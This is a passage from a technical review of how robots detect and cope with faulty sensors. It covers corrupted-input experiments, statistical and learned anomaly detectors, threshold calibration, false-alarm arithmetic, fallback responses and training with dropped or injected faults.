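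They then corrupted one kind of input at a time. The images had black boxes, altered lighting or a rotation; the depth images had boxes or a rotation; and the force readings had zeros or random noise. Each figure in the table is the percentage of successful insertions over 150 trials. "Used" means the policy received the corrupted input, and "replaced" means the three steps were active.

| Model | All inputs good | Bad images: used / replaced | Bad depth: used / replaced | Bad force: used / replaced |
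|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7 | 29.3 / 80.7 | 0.7 / 82.0 | 81.3 / 78.0 |
| Same method, trained without force | 96.7 | 5.3 / 78.7 | 14.0 / 44.7 | – |
| MFM, an earlier method | 100 | 50.0 / 8.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 18.7 / 57.3 |

Replacing bad images or depth readings restored most of the lost performance. The distance penalty seems essential. Without it, the method succeeded in 99.3% of trials with good inputs but in only 0.7% when it had to replace the images. MFM detected bad images almost as well as the full method, yet replacing them cut its success from 50% to 8.7%. Replacing an input that was correctly flagged as bad can therefore do more harm than the fault if the policy cannot work with the substitute.

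When the force readings were bad, replacing them slightly lowered success, from 81.3% to 78.0%, a difference of five trials out of 150 that could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy may be ignoring force, because the images contain much of the same information. That can be only part of the explanation, since bad force readings would not have lowered success from 96.7% to 81.3% if the policy ignored force. More likely, the false readings did moderate harm, and the policy did about as badly with no force reading as with a false one. The corruption was also fairly mild. A force of zero is a normal reading when the peg touches nothing, and Lee and colleagues had clipped the largest and smallest 3% of the force values before training, because 30 N and 100 N mean much the same in this task.

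Force was much more useful as a substitute for other sensors. When the depth images were bad, the full method succeeded in 82.0% of trials, compared with 44.7% for the version trained without force. When the ordinary camera images were bad, the gap was only 2 points, presumably because the depth camera captures the same scene.

The experiment is a limited guide to real faults. It was a simulation, only one input was bad at a time, and the robot's reading of its own hand position was always correct. The software also drew a new type of corruption at every step, so the experiment did not test a sensor that stays wrong in the same way for several seconds.

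### Robots with touch and a wrist camera

Newer systems have been tested on real hardware. Jin and colleagues had a robot arm wipe a whiteboard and pick up tofu, with 20 trials for each task and condition. They removed either the wrist camera or both touch pads for the whole trial and kept a second camera that viewed the scene.

| Available inputs | Wiping (% success) | Tofu (% success) |
|---|---|---|
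| Everything | 80 | 85 |
| No wrist camera | 70 | 75 |
| No touch | 60 | 55 |
| No wrist camera, best of three other touch-based models | 0 | 0 |
| No touch, best of three other touch-based models | 30 | 35 |

The drop without the wrist camera is small enough to be chance, since 14 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 85%. The difference from the other models is clear, but it probably owes much to preparation. Jin and colleagues had trained the sensor-reading part of their model with missing inputs, and the mask marked which inputs were absent. One of the other models received black images instead, which it could not distinguish from a dark scene. The tests did not require any model to detect a faulty sensor.

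A separate test on recordings shows how far one type of sensor can replace another. The model had to judge whether the gripper was touching the object and classify the contact as absent, light, medium or strong.

| Available inputs | Contact correct (%) | Strength correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pads and wrist camera | 99.06 | 91.37 |
| Both pads | 99.91 | 93.25 |
| Left pad | 95.56 | 84.02 |
| Right pad | 87.69 | 85.04 |
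| Left pad and wrist camera | 94.53 | 84.44 |
| Right pad and wrist camera | 92.91 | 83.93 |
| Wrist camera | 92.22 | 78.97 |

The camera's 92.22% accuracy at judging contact is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the most common answer would be right 81.37% of the time. Adding the camera improves the contact judgement when only the right pad works, but slightly worsens it when only the left pad works. The comparison favours touch because Jin and colleagues derived the correct answers from the pads' own readings.

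The confidence figures are more worrying than the accuracy. Jin and colleagues report the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), so a model that gave each of the four strength categories 25% would score 1.39. The trained model scored 0.22 with touch alone, but 1.42 with only the wrist camera. That is worse than giving every category equal probability, even though the model's top answer was right 79% of the time with the camera. This can happen only if it gave the right answer very little probability in many of the cases it got wrong. The camera can therefore replace touch in most cases, but the model then makes confident errors that a validity mask does not correct.

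### What force shows and images do not

Some information is available from only one sensor. If the carrying robot's force sensor clips at 50 N, it gives the same reading for any larger force, whether the person stumbled or the bar hit a door frame, but a camera may show which happened. In other cases, a force sensor may show what a camera can't. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm dropped an object because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. Pathak and Krishna created each failure, so they knew its cause.

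A small classifier using wrist force and gripper data identified the right cause in 98.6% of cases. The best of several image classifiers reached 54.5%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common cause. Images worked well for failures to find an object, reaching 91.0%. Pathak and Krishna point out that part of the gap between the two kinds of data is built into the simulation, because its images do not show weight or friction. Real cameras might pick up some clues, such as an arm that sags under a heavy load.

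Pathak and Krishna tested each classifier for shortcuts before accepting its accuracy figure. They retrained it with scrambled labels, tried new camera angles and took the training and test cases from separate simulation runs. One image classifier for failures in placing an object scored 99.8% at first but only 60.5% from new angles, because it had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture. Designers who want to use one sense as a backup for another should run similar tests, since a backup that has learned a shortcut fails when the scene changes.

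The study also asked when a robot should act on its own diagnosis, read another sensor or ask a person. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one followed by a correct one costs 11, and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives the right cause 80% of the time, a vague answer 15% and a wrong one 5%. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10p, asking: 6 − 1.5p.

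Asking has a lower expected penalty than acting when p, the robot's probability of being right, is below 0.588. For a robot that is right 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. Reading the force data carries a penalty of 0.5, so a robot that could use the data as well as the classifier does would have an expected penalty of only about 1.6 and no reason to interrupt anyone.

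Six general-purpose models that take images and text did much worse than this. From images alone, none did better on the dropped objects than always guessing the most common cause, which was right in 40% of the test cases. When Pathak and Krishna gave the models the force data as ten lines of text instead of the images, four of the six rose to between 46% and 54%. Asking a person raised the four models with usable data to between 70% and 81%, but this mostly reflected how reliable the person's answers were. When the answers described what a bystander might see instead of naming a listed cause, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%.

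None of the models changed how often it asked questions when the price of a question changed. Their stated confidence could not have guided the decision to ask either. On the dropped objects, Qwen2.5-VL always gave a confidence of 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

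## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

Range limits and residual checks catch faults that an engineer anticipated. A shift detector doesn't need a list of faults because it learns from recordings of normal operation. It scores how much each new input differs from those recordings and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detect, Reject, Correct used one such score to choose which sensor to discard.

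### How detectors score an input

The simplest score is the distance from the training mean. For a list of readings x, let μ be the mean of the training data and Σ their covariance, a table of how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose that software rescales the carrying robot's force and speed so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9 because the robot moves faster when the person pushes harder. A force and a speed that are both two standard deviations above the mean give a score of 4.2, which is ordinary. A force two above the mean with a speed two below it gives 80, although neither value is unusual by itself.

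This distance works best when normal data form a single oval cloud. Kernel density estimation does not assume this. It places a small bump on every training example, adds up the bumps to estimate the density p̂(x), and uses −log p̂(x) as the score. The estimate becomes less reliable as the number of readings in each input grows, because the training examples then lie far apart.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses the input into a few numbers with one part, f, and expands it again with another, g. The score is the reconstruction error,

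z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

A network trained only on normal data should reconstruct normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a high reconstruction error can flag an unfamiliar input. A network with too much capacity may also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs accurately, which gives them a low error, so they can go undetected.

Ensemble disagreement uses M networks that each predict the next state of the robot. The score is the spread of their predictions ŝₘ around the average s̄:

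z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖².

It misses any error that all the networks share. A learned dynamics model avoids this problem by waiting for the next state and comparing it with the predictions. In one version, each network in an ensemble draws several possible next states from its predicted distribution, and the score is the error of the closest one:

z = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖².

The prediction depends on the robot's last state and last command, so this score can expose a reading that is ordinary on its own but does not follow from the command. For example, if the command is to drive forward and the measured position stays the same, both values are common, but the position does not match the prediction.

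Faults too small to show up in one reading can add up over time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, follows an error signal e, such as the difference between the wrist reading and the force implied by the robot's motors:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k).

Here ν is the signal's normal average, and k is an allowance that lets the sum fall back to zero when nothing is wrong. Suppose the difference normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 2 N, k is 1.5 N, and the alarm limit is 15 N. A 3 N bias is hard to spot in any single reading, but it raises the sum by about 1.5 N per reading. At ten readings a second, the alarm comes after about a second. False alarms would occur about once every 11 hours if the noise is independent between readings. As with averaging, a constant error in the friction estimate would look like a sensor bias.

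A detector can also compute statistics over a window of readings, such as the mean, variance and slope, and score those. A force reading stuck at 4.1 N has an ordinary mean but zero variance.

### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural cut-off, so designers set the threshold from normal runs. A common rule is to take a high percentile of the scores, such as the 99th, or the highest score of all. Conformal calibration is a more careful version that limits the rate of false alarms:

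1. Record n normal runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n values and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

A new normal run then raises an alarm with probability at most α. With 19 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. The new run brings the total to 20, and each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run has it is 1 in 20. By the same reasoning, a 1% limit needs at least 99 runs.

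The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the old runs and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. A rougher floor, a heavier bar or a partner who walks differently breaks this assumption. Treating successive readings from one run as separate normal cases also breaks it, because neighbouring readings resemble each other. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

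### Nine faults on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a craft fires one of three engines, or none, to land on a pad. The craft's eight readings give its position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. Every run used one trained policy that lands reliably. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. Mittag and colleagues then made 20 runs for each of nine faults, starting the fault at step 166.

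They added the five faults that affect readings by altering the recordings afterwards. For the four that affect the engines or the craft's movement, they ran the simulation with the fault active so that the policy could respond to it.

Scores can also rise during a run for harmless reasons, such as the craft nearing landing. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run. They found that the scores of one detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, mostly reflected elapsed time. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the fault, but only 0.539 when they compared matching steps.

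The table shows the best detector for each fault. The fourth column is the share of normal steps the detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The last column is the average delay before an alarm at the threshold the detector actually used. A delay of 334 steps means no alarm came before the run ended.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged (%) | Delay (steps) |
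|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden offset with extra variation | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Engine command stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9 | 45 |
| Movements larger than normal | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17.0 | 297 |
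| Movements that grow gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 48.7 | 326 |
| Delayed readings | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 84.6 | 323 |
| Larger movements for one engine only | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 87.6 | 334 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a real state of the craft from up to ten steps earlier, so the values look ordinary both individually and in combination. A detector can only find the delay by comparing the readings with the commands or with earlier readings, and even the dynamics model reached only 0.697. The delays were added to the recordings afterwards, so the policy never acted on late readings in this test. On a real robot, the delay would also disturb the movement, which might make it easier to notice.

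The same reasoning applies to other in-range faults. Suppose the forces in the carrying robot's training data have a standard deviation of 3 N. A 3 N bias moves each reading by one standard deviation, so a detector that scores single readings by their distance from the mean would have an AUROC of only 0.64.

The nine faults don't include clipping or a sensor stuck at one value. The stuck fault affects an engine, and the gradual one affects the craft's physics. A clipped force would probably be easy to detect if the sensor's limit is far outside the training range, as 50 N is for a model trained on forces up to 12 N. If the limit is within that range, only the flat stretch would be unusual, and a detector would have to score whole windows of readings to find it.

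A high AUROC also did not guarantee an early alarm. The dynamics model had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Window statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps. All the results come from one simple simulation and one policy, so the ranking of detectors may not carry over to a robot with many more sensors. Delayed readings will probably be hard to detect on such a robot too, because the difficulty comes from the nature of the fault.

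### Unusual inputs and failing robots

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. In Mahato and Ren's tests, altered image colours never made the robot fail, so a detector that reacted to strange colours would have stopped it needlessly. A robot can also fail in a familiar scene, such as when it loses its grip on a block it has picked up many times. Robot monitors differ mainly in how they deal with these two cases.

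*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best score uses a network trained to map observations from successful runs to a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from zero, so the score is the squared length of the network's output. The threshold at each moment of the task is the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. Conformal calibration sets the margin so that most successful runs stay below the threshold from start to finish.

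Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successes that it leaves alone. It was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures average the best score for each case, so they somewhat overstate how well any single monitor did.

Xu and colleagues also tested the real robot in scenes that broke exchangeability, either by crumpling the towel and adding a spatula or by using a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set on ordinary scenes, the monitor sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. They point out that the robot was slow and jerky in many of these runs, so the alarms were not entirely wrong. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene helped, but a designer can collect those runs only after noticing the change.

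*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, describes FIPER, which raises an alarm only after detecting both an unfamiliar observation and scattered actions. To measure unfamiliarity, a fixed network g with random weights converts each observation O into a list of numbers, and another network f learns to reproduce g's output on successful runs. The score ‖f(O) − g(O)‖² is small for familiar observations and tends to be larger for new ones. To measure scatter, FIPER draws many possible plans from the robot's policy and computes their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups. Entropy suits this purpose better than variance, because the plans of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right have a high variance even when it has learned both routes well.

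Römer and colleagues tested five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table shows how the rule and the threshold affect the result.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught (%) | Successes left alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59 | 87 |
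| Both scores are high | Band for the whole run | 72 | 84 |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each moment | 92 | 65 |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93 | 43 |
| Either score is high | Band for the whole run | 98 | 18 |
| Either score is high | Separate for each moment | 100 | 5 |

Römer and colleagues' headline result, a balanced accuracy of 78%, comes from the third row, where the monitor also flagged about a third of the successful runs. Their mathematical limit on false alarms applies to the constant threshold and the band but not to the separate thresholds, which control the error at each moment, so a long run has many chances to exceed one. Some of the excess false alarms also come from successful runs in altered scenes, which calibration on ordinary runs cannot cover.

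Sentinel, a monitor by Agia and colleagues, compares a robot's overlapping plans and adds up their disagreement over the whole run. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores in this way can increase accuracy but delays the alarm, and they attribute much of the gain to failed runs lasting longer. Sentinel's comparison is also too slow for a robot that replans several times a second. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it needed 256 sampled plans and took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for the FAIL-Detect score on the same task.

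Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, made the comparison cheap enough for large vision-language-action models. Their software compares the unexecuted part of the previous plan with the start of the new one, using one sampled plan each time:

c = average of |old planned position − new planned position| / v,

where v is roughly how far the new plan moves in each direction. The same disagreement therefore counts for more in a slow, precise movement. Heavy smoothing, 0.9 times the old score plus 0.1 times the new one, prevents a single change of plan from raising an alarm. A second score is the Mahalanobis distance of the numbers in the model's last layer from their training average, which the software calculates separately for each future step in the plan. An alarm follows if either score is too high.

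The comparison of plans works well when the robot moves jerkily, and the distance score works better when it keeps repeating a failed movement. Together the two scores add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision. Seligmann and colleagues tested them on six real tasks and in simulation with two models, X-VLA and π0.5. Their measure combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with the share of failures caught, and 1.0 is perfect.

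In simulation, the combination scored 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. Comparing plans alone was slightly more accurate, scoring 0.96 and 0.75, but the combination gave earlier warnings for X-VLA. Sentinel scored 1.00 for X-VLA but only 0.45 for π0.5, which suggests that designers should test a monitor on the exact model it will supervise.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures in which both the features and the actions look consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instructions. They also say that nobody should rely on it alone for safety around people. The carrying robot with a stuck force sensor is probably such a case, because a steady push produces smooth plans that agree with one another.

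Monitors can also look for signs of failure inside the robot's own model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found that small classifiers applied to the internal activity of one such model, π0.5, matched or outperformed monitors that use a separate vision-language model to judge the robot's progress.

### Finding the faulty channel

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the sensor at fault. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a humanoid robot that checks every sensor channel 50 times a second. A recurrent network learns normal movement in simulation and predicts an expected value and a variance for each channel. Each channel's score is the negative log-likelihood of its reading, which is high when the reading is far from the expected value relative to the usual variation. The monitor raises an alarm if any channel's score exceeds its highest score in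 the calibration runs by five standard deviations, or if the average score over all channels exceeds its own highest value in those runs by three.

Checking each channel separately matters because averaging the scores weakens the signal from a single faulty channel. If one of 100 channels has a score of 30 and the others have a score of 1, the average rises only from 1 to 1.29. When Munn and colleagues compared designs, using the highest channel score instead of the average improved detection more than any other choice.

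The monitor was calibrated on three one-minute runs and then tested on a real Unitree G1 robot. The faults included collisions, extra loads, weak motors, late readings and noisy sensors. Together with a simple range check, the monitor caught 56 of 63 faulty runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. The best of the other methods caught 18 faulty runs. The false alarm came in a ten-minute run. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate per run from under 1% to about 30%, so the rate over a working day remains uncertain.

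Calibration on the real robot trains the monitor to ignore constant differences between the robot and the simulation, such as a joint sensor that always reads slightly high. If a sensor already has a bias during the three minutes of calibration, the monitor will treat that bias as normal.

For robots that push against things, the forecast itself can serve as a detector. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, trained a robot arm to insert USB and power plugs. Once a second, its policy predicts the next two seconds of movement and contact force, and carries out the first second. Fifty times a second, the software compares the predicted force F̂ with the measured one F:

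e = ‖F̂ − F‖₁ = Σ |F̂ᵢ − Fᵢ|,

added up over three forces and three torques. If the sum exceeds a limit of between 11 and 16, depending on the task, the robot pauses and calls a person. The alarm caught every failure, and 98.8% of the alarms were right on average. Monitoring errors in position instead of force gave a precision of 73.2%. Huang and colleagues chose the limit for each task so that it caught every failure, and they do not mention separate data for that choice. With 50 trials per task, the precision on new trials may be lower.

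The method would work differently on the carrying robot, which uses the wrist reading for both the forecast and the comparison. Huang and colleagues calculate the force from the torques in the arm's joints, so a saturated wrist sensor would not affect their value. In the push that rises from 30 to 80 N, a forecast made at 0.2 seconds that continues the rise gives 80 N at 0.5 seconds. The clipped reading is 50 N, so the 30 N difference would raise an alarm. A forecast made after the readings have been flat for a while would be about 50 N and match the clipped reading. A constant bias also cancels out if it passes through the forecast unchanged. The check is therefore best at catching the start of a fault, using forecasts made before it began.

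Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a detector to choose among sensors. A world model is a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. Theirs keeps a summary *h* of the past and describes the present situation by a set of hidden numbers *z*. It estimates *z* twice, once from the past alone and once with the current sensor inputs *x* included. The surprise is the distance between the two distributions:

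surprise = KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ].

When the surprise is unusually high, the software looks for a subset of the sensors that produces less surprise, and the policy acts on that subset. Seven sensors have 127 possible subsets, so a faster search ranks the sensors first instead of trying every combination, and it performed about as well as the full search. The model also has to train with randomly missing sensors, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself raise the surprise.

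In a driving simulator, Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, unstable brightness or late images. Their method generally lost less performance than agents trained normally, on noisy images, or with missing sensors but no way to choose among sensors. Late images still steadily reduced its performance, consistent with the difficulty of delayed readings on the lunar lander. The test favoured the method because at least one sensor always worked and four of the seven inputs were top-down maps drawn by the simulator, which a real car would have to build from its other sensors.

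Choosing the least surprising sensors can fail when something surprising really happens. If the person carrying the bar stumbles, a working force sensor returns a large, unexpected reading, while a pose estimator with a blocked view may return an ordinary posture. The rule would then favour the unsupported posture estimate over the correct force reading. A safer design would act cautiously when sensors disagree, until another check identifies the faulty one.

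### Fifty-four alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny can be unworkable for a system that makes many decisions. At 15 decisions a second, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal inputs raises

15 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 54 false alarms an hour.

If each one takes a person half a minute to deal with, that is 27 minutes of work for every hour the robot runs.

Acting only after several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because successive inputs are very similar. On the carrying robot, neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 samples, so one odd reading can keep the score high for two seconds. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion, and would occur about once in two years of continuous running.

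If a false alarm is followed by another 90% of the time, the 54 alarms an hour come in about 5.4 bursts averaging ten alarms each. A burst has at least three alarms with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so the three-in-a-row rule reduces wrong stops only from 5.4 to 4.4 an hour. Requiring 30 alarms in a row would reduce them to about one every four hours, but the robot would then act on a faulty sensor for two seconds before responding. If a real fault occurs once in 100 hours, 4.4 wrong stops an hour would mean 440 wrong stops for every justified one.

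Waiting for more evidence helps against isolated spikes. FIPER wrongly flagged far fewer successful runs when Römer and colleagues added up its scores over a short window than when they based the alarm on a single moment, and the window delayed detection only slightly. Another solution is to calibrate the alarm on the highest score of each run, so that correlation within a run no longer matters. False alarms can still be frequent, because if each carrying run lasts 30 seconds, a 5% limit per run allows six an hour.

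Mahato and Ren's results show that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many warnings to be a usable alarm. They trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activity to recognise the steps just before a failure. On failed runs with part of the image covered, its AUROC was 0.972. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed even with an undisturbed view. The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high, because training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions. On runs with a shaking camera image, which the classifier had not trained on, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

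### What to do after an alarm

The mildest response is to stop using the suspect sensor. This requires an alarm that identifies the sensor and a model that has learned to work without it. If a camera is the only sensor, a robot can run on its own predictions for a short time. Zollicoffer and colleagues reject an image when its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, and let the world model predict the next state instead. The predictions drift from reality, so the software realigns the model when it next accepts an image. The researchers suggest using this time for a cautious action such as pulling over.

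Slowing down is useful when the cause of an alarm is unclear. At half the speed, a robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy and moves half as far before the next check. The training and calibration data should include slow runs, since otherwise the slow movement may be unfamiliar and keep the alarm on.

Handing control to a person works if the person is ready and the alarms are rare. Huang and colleagues designed their force check so that one expert could supervise several robots. After an alarm, the robot pauses, its arm goes slack, and the expert guides the plug into the socket by hand. This is safe with a plug that weighs a few grams. On the carrying robot, a slack arm would drop the bar unless the motors kept supporting the weight. A driver who has to take over a moving car has much less time to react.

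Stopping is the usual last resort, but it can create a new danger. Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a 10 kg load at 0.8 metres per second. If the robot stops within 0.05 seconds, stopping the load takes an average force of 160 N, part of which acts on the person's hands. Spreading the stop over one second reduces the force to 8 N, but the robot travels another 0.4 metres using readings that may be wrong. If the load has already pinned the person against a wall, a robot that locks its wheels keeps them trapped.

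A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a two-legged robot such as Cassie falls when its motors shut down. Munn and colleagues therefore gave their humanoid three responses: a safe stop, a controlled fall and a recovery movement. For the carrying robot, a sensible fallback is to slow to a halt over about a second, keep holding up the bar, and let the arm yield when the person pushes it. The arm could control that yielding using its joint torques rather than the wrist sensor that caused the alarm.

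## Training predictors on faulty inputs

Blanking a suspect channel after an alarm helps only if the predictor can work without that channel. Most predictors cannot, because they were trained only on complete windows of data from healthy sensors. Engineers can change this by corrupting some of the training inputs while keeping the target outputs the same.

Ordinary training repeats a loop:

1. Draw a batch of recorded windows *x* with their right answers *y*.
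2. Compute the forecasts f(x).
3. Measure the loss.
4. Adjust the model's internal numbers to lower it.

Sensor dropout, injected faults and adversarial training all change the windows between steps 1 and 2. Pretraining is a separate, earlier loop in which the model reconstructs corrupted readings instead of forecasting.

### Blanked channels

Sensor dropout training blanks whole channels at random, so the model learns not to rely on any single one. Blanked channels are usually set to zero, which is each channel's average after the data is rescaled.

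A small example shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the wrist sensor and an estimate from the robot's motors both measure the push exactly, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the two. A third of the training windows contain both channels, a third only the wrist sensor and a third only the motor estimate. The average squared error is smallest when both weights are ⅔. For a push 9 N above average, the forecast is 12 N above average when both channels work and 6 N above when only one does. Ordinary training would have made the forecast exact when both channels work.

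The loss of accuracy disappears in this example if the model also receives a marker for each missing channel, because it can then use half of each reading when both are present and all of one when the other is missing. A neural network without markers may partly detect missing channels, since a real channel rarely stays at exactly its average for a whole window.

### Injected faults

A designer can also add simulated biases, noise, drift or stuck values to some training windows. If biases are common in training, the model learns to rely less on a channel's absolute level. Suppose pushes vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3 N, and a fifth of the windows carry a random bias with the same standard deviation. A model with no way to recognise the bias does best to multiply each deviation from the average by 9 / (9 + 0.2 × 9) = 0.83. It then estimates a real push 6 N above average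 as only 5 N above, even when the sensor is healthy.

### Adversarial perturbations

Adversarial training searches for the small change δ to each window that does the most harm, and trains on the result:

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with every element of δ between −ε and ε.

A common search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε),

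where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and α is the step size. In MuViS-C, the benchmark of models that estimate one quantity from others, Brandt and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.05 to 0.3 standard deviations with 7 or 20 steps, and perturbed a quarter or half of each batch.

Adversarial training teaches a model to avoid calculations that amplify small input errors. If a push was 30 N and is now 40 N, extending the trend predicts 2 × 40 − 30 = 50 N, while repeating the last value predicts 40 N. If each reading can be perturbed by up to ε = 0.5 N, the repeated value can shift by up to 0.5 N and the extended trend by up to 1.5 N. Adversarial training therefore favours repeating the last value, although extending the trend gives a better forecast when the push really is rising.

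### Rebuilding corrupted channels

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, pretrained a transformer on one-second windows of 11 signals from race cars. They split each batch into three parts and corrupted about a tenth of the readings, usually a whole channel at a time. One part had its readings replaced with the channel's average, one received a constant offset of up to three standard deviations, and one received random noise. The loss covers only the corrupted positions Mᵢ of each part:

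L = Σᵢ (1/|Mᵢ|) Σ (x − x̂)²,

where x is the original reading and x̂ the model's reconstruction. Copying the corrupted input would give a large error, so the model has to use the other channels, and learns to discount a channel that contradicts them. The team then froze this part of the model and trained a small output network on the real target, the car's sideways speed. Together with the forward speed this gives the side-slip angle, arctan(v_y / v_x), which stability control uses to set the brake forces. At 40 metres per second forward and 2 sideways, the angle is 2.9 degrees.

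Freezing probably reduces accuracy, because a description good for rebuilding sensor readings may leave out details that the target depends on.

The tests used recordings from the training track and from a new one. The pretrained model handled faults better than a model with no pretraining or one that had only learned to fill in averages, even when a channel returned twice its true value, a fault absent from its pretraining. The team also used the model in place of a physical sensor in the controller of a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a race track. When sensors were faulty, a model trained only on healthy data could send the car off the track, while the pretrained one kept it racing reliably. Few tests of these methods use a real vehicle that acts on its own estimates.

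### Cassie and the robot arms

In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues applied sensor dropout to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their network, the robust multimodal encoder, converts each camera image into a list of numbers and combines the lists in a small transformer. If a camera fails, the software leaves out its list. Joint-sensor readings enter the network together, along with a 1 for each working sensor and a 0 for each failed one. During training, the software picks a random group of inputs and drops each one with a fixed probability, always keeping at least one input.

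The camera tests used five simulated tasks, with colour and depth images from two viewpoints. The table gives the average success rate when one image was missing.

| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing (%) | Same encoder, no dropout (%) | Learns to reconstruct missing images (%) | Encoder with dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100 | 17 | 72 | 86 |
| Pick up household objects | 83 | 18 | 62 | 79 |
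| Stack cubes | 96 | 15 | 72 | 82 |
| Open a drawer | 81 | 19 | 70 | 79 |
| Open a door | 76 | 28 | 65 | 77 |

The third column shows that dropout matters more than the design of the network. An encoder that accepts any set of images is of little use if it always received all of them in training. With only one of the four images left, the policy trained with dropout kept about 70% to 80% of its performance without failures.

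The two-legged robot Cassie falls when its motors shut down, so its policy has to keep it walking when a sensor fails. Peri and colleagues considered four sensors, which measure the angle and speed of the left and right shin and tarsus (the segment below the shin). They trained the policy in simulation and had the real robot walk 2.43 metres at a commanded 0.25 metres per second, which should take 9.72 seconds. The ordinary policy received zeros from failed sensors.

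| Failed sensors | Ordinary policy (s) | Trained with dropout (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.96 | 10.07 |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.25 |
| Right shin | Fell | 9.21 |
| Left tarsus | 12 | 7.75 |
| Right tarsus | 13 | 8.11 |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.73 |
| All four | Fell | 7.65 |

Each entry averages only two trials, so the differences in time mean little. The clear result is that one policy fell and the other did not. With all four sensors gone, the robot walked about 27% faster than commanded, but the ordinary policy with healthy sensors was also too fast. In every condition, the robot took 25 to 27 seconds to turn through a full circle, against an ideal of 24.

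Peri and colleagues also tried filling in the missing values with a network that predicted them from the previous ten states. In simulation, the predictions were accurate for the first five to ten steps, but their error grew quickly around steps 15 to 20, and Cassie fell after about 250 steps. The researchers suspect that small errors pushed the robot into positions the network had rarely encountered, which made its next errors larger.

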